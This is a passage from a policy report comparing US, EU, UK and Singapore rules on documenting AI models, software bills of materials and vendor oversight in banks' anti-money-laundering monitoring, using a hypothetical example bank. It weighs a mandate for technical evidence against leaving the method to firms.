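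None of this is compulsory. Banks do not have to use the framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework covers only banks that the OCC supervises, which hold about two-thirds of US bank assets.

The OCC suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The example bank's language model only drafts text, but a misleading draft may lead an analyst to dismiss an alert, so the bank should probably not put the model in the lowest risk category.

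On 16 September, state supervisors published their own framework for examining state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms through the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks and that the framework lists questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The framework includes generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). If the example bank had a state charter, an examiner could therefore use the framework to review the language model that SR 26-2 leaves out.

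Banks that want more detail can use a voluntary framework from February 2026, which adapts general AI guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to finance. It includes a questionnaire, a guidebook and a table matching risks with controls, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Executives and regulators developed it together.

### American guidance on vendors

The example bank's records are weakest for the vendor's model, and the agencies may soon ask for less in this area. In September 2026, they proposed guidance to replace their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers, and they have extended the comment period to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until they finalize the replacement.

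Under the 2023 guidance, the agencies expect a bank to have an inventory of all its suppliers. The proposed update says only that an inventory "may be useful" and allows a bank to leave out low-risk suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The update also drops the lists of points to consider when negotiating a contract. Both versions concern relationships with suppliers, so even a complete inventory would not show which libraries a supplier's software contains.

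The name-matching vendor would probably still count as higher-risk, because the proposed definition includes suppliers whose disruption could cause a significant breach of the law. But if the vendor refused to supply a list of libraries, the bank could decide to accept other evidence instead. Examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment". The bank would remain responsible for what the vendor did on its behalf.

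Supervisors can also examine some vendors directly. The OCC (2026) notes in a cybersecurity report that the Bank Service Company Act lets it examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks. This could be more effective than asking each bank to investigate the same vendor, particularly if the vendor will show its training data only to a regulator.

### The European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It comes closer than any of the American rules to requiring a bill of materials from the bank itself. Detailed standards under the Act require firms to track the third-party libraries, including open-source ones, in services that support critical or important functions. A function qualifies if its failure would seriously impair the firm's compliance with financial law, so money-laundering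 monitoring almost certainly qualifies.

DORA's standards do not require a particular format, so a bank could keep its list in a spreadsheet. But the bank must also scan systems that support these functions for known flaws at least once a week. An accurate SBOM that software can search would make that much easier.

The same standards require firms to:

- protect the integrity of source code, whether the firm or a supplier wrote it;
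- reduce the risk that somebody tampers with a system during development, maintenance or deployment;
- protect logs against tampering and deletion.

Model signing suits the second requirement and hash-linked logs suit the third. Neither is compulsory, and an examiner might accept strict access controls and code reviews instead. If a bank uses certificates to sign its models, the standards also require it to keep a register of certificates for its important systems and to plan for changing its cryptography as attacks improve. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a good reason to test that plan.

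The Cyber Resilience Act covers the vendor. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. The vendor must then produce an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies, which are the libraries it uses directly. If the invented TreeFast library were inside one of those libraries, a legally sufficient SBOM might omit it. The SBOM duty does not require the vendor to list training data.

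The vendor must give the SBOM to the authorities if they ask, but does not have to give it to customers, so the example bank would need a contract to get a copy. Products that went on sale before the deadline are generally exempt from the main duties unless the vendor substantially changes them, so version 4.2 might never need an SBOM. The Act also might not apply if the vendor moved the model to its own servers and sold only access to it.

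The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It does not list banks' money-laundering monitoring or sanctions screening as high-risk, so all three of the example bank's models should fall outside that category as long as the bank uses them only for monitoring. If the bank also used the money-laundering score to refuse loans, it would need to reconsider whether that model is high-risk.

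The classification matters because developers of high-risk systems must document where their training data came from and how people labelled it. They must also keep test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, but this legal requirement does not extend to cryptographic signatures on model files. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as credit scoring.

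Publishers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including publishing a summary of each model's training content, even if they release its weights freely. The summary could partly fill a gap in the example bank's AI-BOM for its language model, but it would not let the bank check for a few hundred poisoned documents.

New EU anti-money-laundering rules, which apply from July 2027, allow banks to use AI when deciding whether to accept or drop a customer, but require meaningful human involvement. A record of the model output the analyst saw would help a bank show that the analyst had enough information to disagree with it.

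### Britain and Singapore

Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied model-risk principles to larger banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Like SR 26-2, the principles are supervisory expectations, but they define a model more broadly and include qualitative outputs, so the example bank's language model could well be in scope.

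The PRA also asks firms to consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that materially affect decisions. It expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards. The example bank could use yearly tests on old matches as part of this, but it would probably also need to ask how the vendor trained the model. The PRA does not require a signature or an AI-BOM for either task.

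In December 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a review of how banks manage AI models, which discussed inventories and whether others could reproduce and audit a model's results. In November 2025, MAS proposed broader guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions, cover generative AI and agents, and call for an inventory of AI uses. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS may consider how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risks. A lineage record would help with reproducibility, but MAS leaves the choice of tools to the firm.

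The example bank's models therefore have a different status in each place. The table assumes the bank is large enough for the American and British guidance to apply.

| Part of the system | SR 26-2 | British principles | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert-scoring model | In scope | In scope | Not high-risk if used only for monitoring |
| Name-matching model | In scope | In scope | Not high-risk if used only for monitoring |
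| Language model | Outside | Probably in scope | Not high-risk for this use, but the publisher has duties |
| Simple fixed rules | Outside | Usually outside, but some controls may be appropriate | Probably not an AI system |

### Matching the rules to technical records

A bank that operates in several countries could use one set of records to answer different regulators. The last column of the table shows the records that best match each requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act specifically requires an SBOM, but the other requirements can be met in other ways.

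| Source of the requirement | Legal force | What it concerns | Technical record that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act | Binding | Independent testing | Signed validation report that names the release's digest |
| New York's Part 504 | Binding on firms it covers | Thresholds, tests and changes | Lineage graph with signed approvals |
| American sanctions rules | Binding | Transaction records for ten years | Decision log with model and watchlist versions |
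| SR 26-2 | Guidance | Model inventory and vendor monitoring | Inventory with digests, and results of daily vendor tests |
| DORA's technical standards | Binding | Libraries, tampering and logs | SBOM, signature checks and hash-linked logs |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding on software makers from December 2027 | Top-level dependencies | SBOM |

The SBOM in the last row belongs to the vendor. The bank would have to create or obtain all the others.

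### The case for requiring technical evidence

A mandate would help most with vendors. A vendor may refuse to provide an SBOM if the example bank is the only customer that asks, but if every bank has to ask, the vendor can create one for each release and give it to all of them. In *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026), community-bank executives said that regulators should set standards because of the added risk from AI suppliers.

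Market pressures are also weaker than usual in financial monitoring, because launderers do not report a bank's failure to detect them. A bank may therefore save money by keeping poor records and never notice the consequences. If it has deleted a file by the time a supervisor finds the problem, nobody can compute that file's digest again.

Such a mandate would have precedents. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give regulators an SBOM. Patients usually can't check the software in a device, and a missed launderer is similarly hard to notice. State attorneys general have asked Congress for stronger rules on AI in finance, whereas the federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

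### The case for leaving the method to firms

Opponents can point to the enforcement cases. The failures at Merrill, Coinbase Europe and Metro Bank came from a bad threshold, coding errors and a faulty data feed, and the supervisors did not blame any of them on somebody secretly replacing a model. A bank that spent money on signing software might have less left for testing thresholds, which would probably catch more launderers.

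SBOM tools are also immature, especially for Python software. If the law required an SBOM but nobody checked its accuracy, vendors could comply with inaccurate ones, and banks might trust them too much. AI-BOMs might be no better, since many have only placeholder text in their description fields.

A detailed rule could also become outdated. If regulators had required one signature algorithm, they might now have to rewrite the rule because of the new cryptographic weaknesses. A safer rule would require secure signatures and let a separate standards body decide which algorithms qualify.

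Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners can use existing tools to check that banks' AI systems operate safely (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). His argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a bank tested its model, but less so for evidence that has to exist before the examiner arrives.

### Certification and a narrower duty

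The FDIC is considering an option between a mandate and leaving each bank to check vendors itself. It wants to help create an independent body that would certify whether vendors meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report from a meeting of trade groups, also recommends that regulators support standards and certification.

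Certification could spare hundreds of small banks from sending the same questionnaire to the same vendor. But a certificate issued in January would not identify the version of the name-matching model that ran in March. To be useful in an investigation, the standard would need to require version numbers, notice of changes and copies of old releases.

Regulators could also adopt a narrow rule requiring a bank to be able to identify the model, threshold and watchlist behind any monitoring decision, including a decision not to raise an alert, for as long as it must keep the transaction records. A large bank might use signed releases and hash-linked logs, while a small one might rely on its vendor's records and a simple change log. An examiner could test either bank by picking 20 old payments, including some that raised no alert, and asking it to produce the versions that handled them.

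This seems better than requiring signatures or SBOMs from every bank. It would address the missing evidence about payments that nobody investigated, and it would not depend on today's tools. It would still need a rule for vendors, because a bank cannot record a version number that its vendor refuses to disclose.
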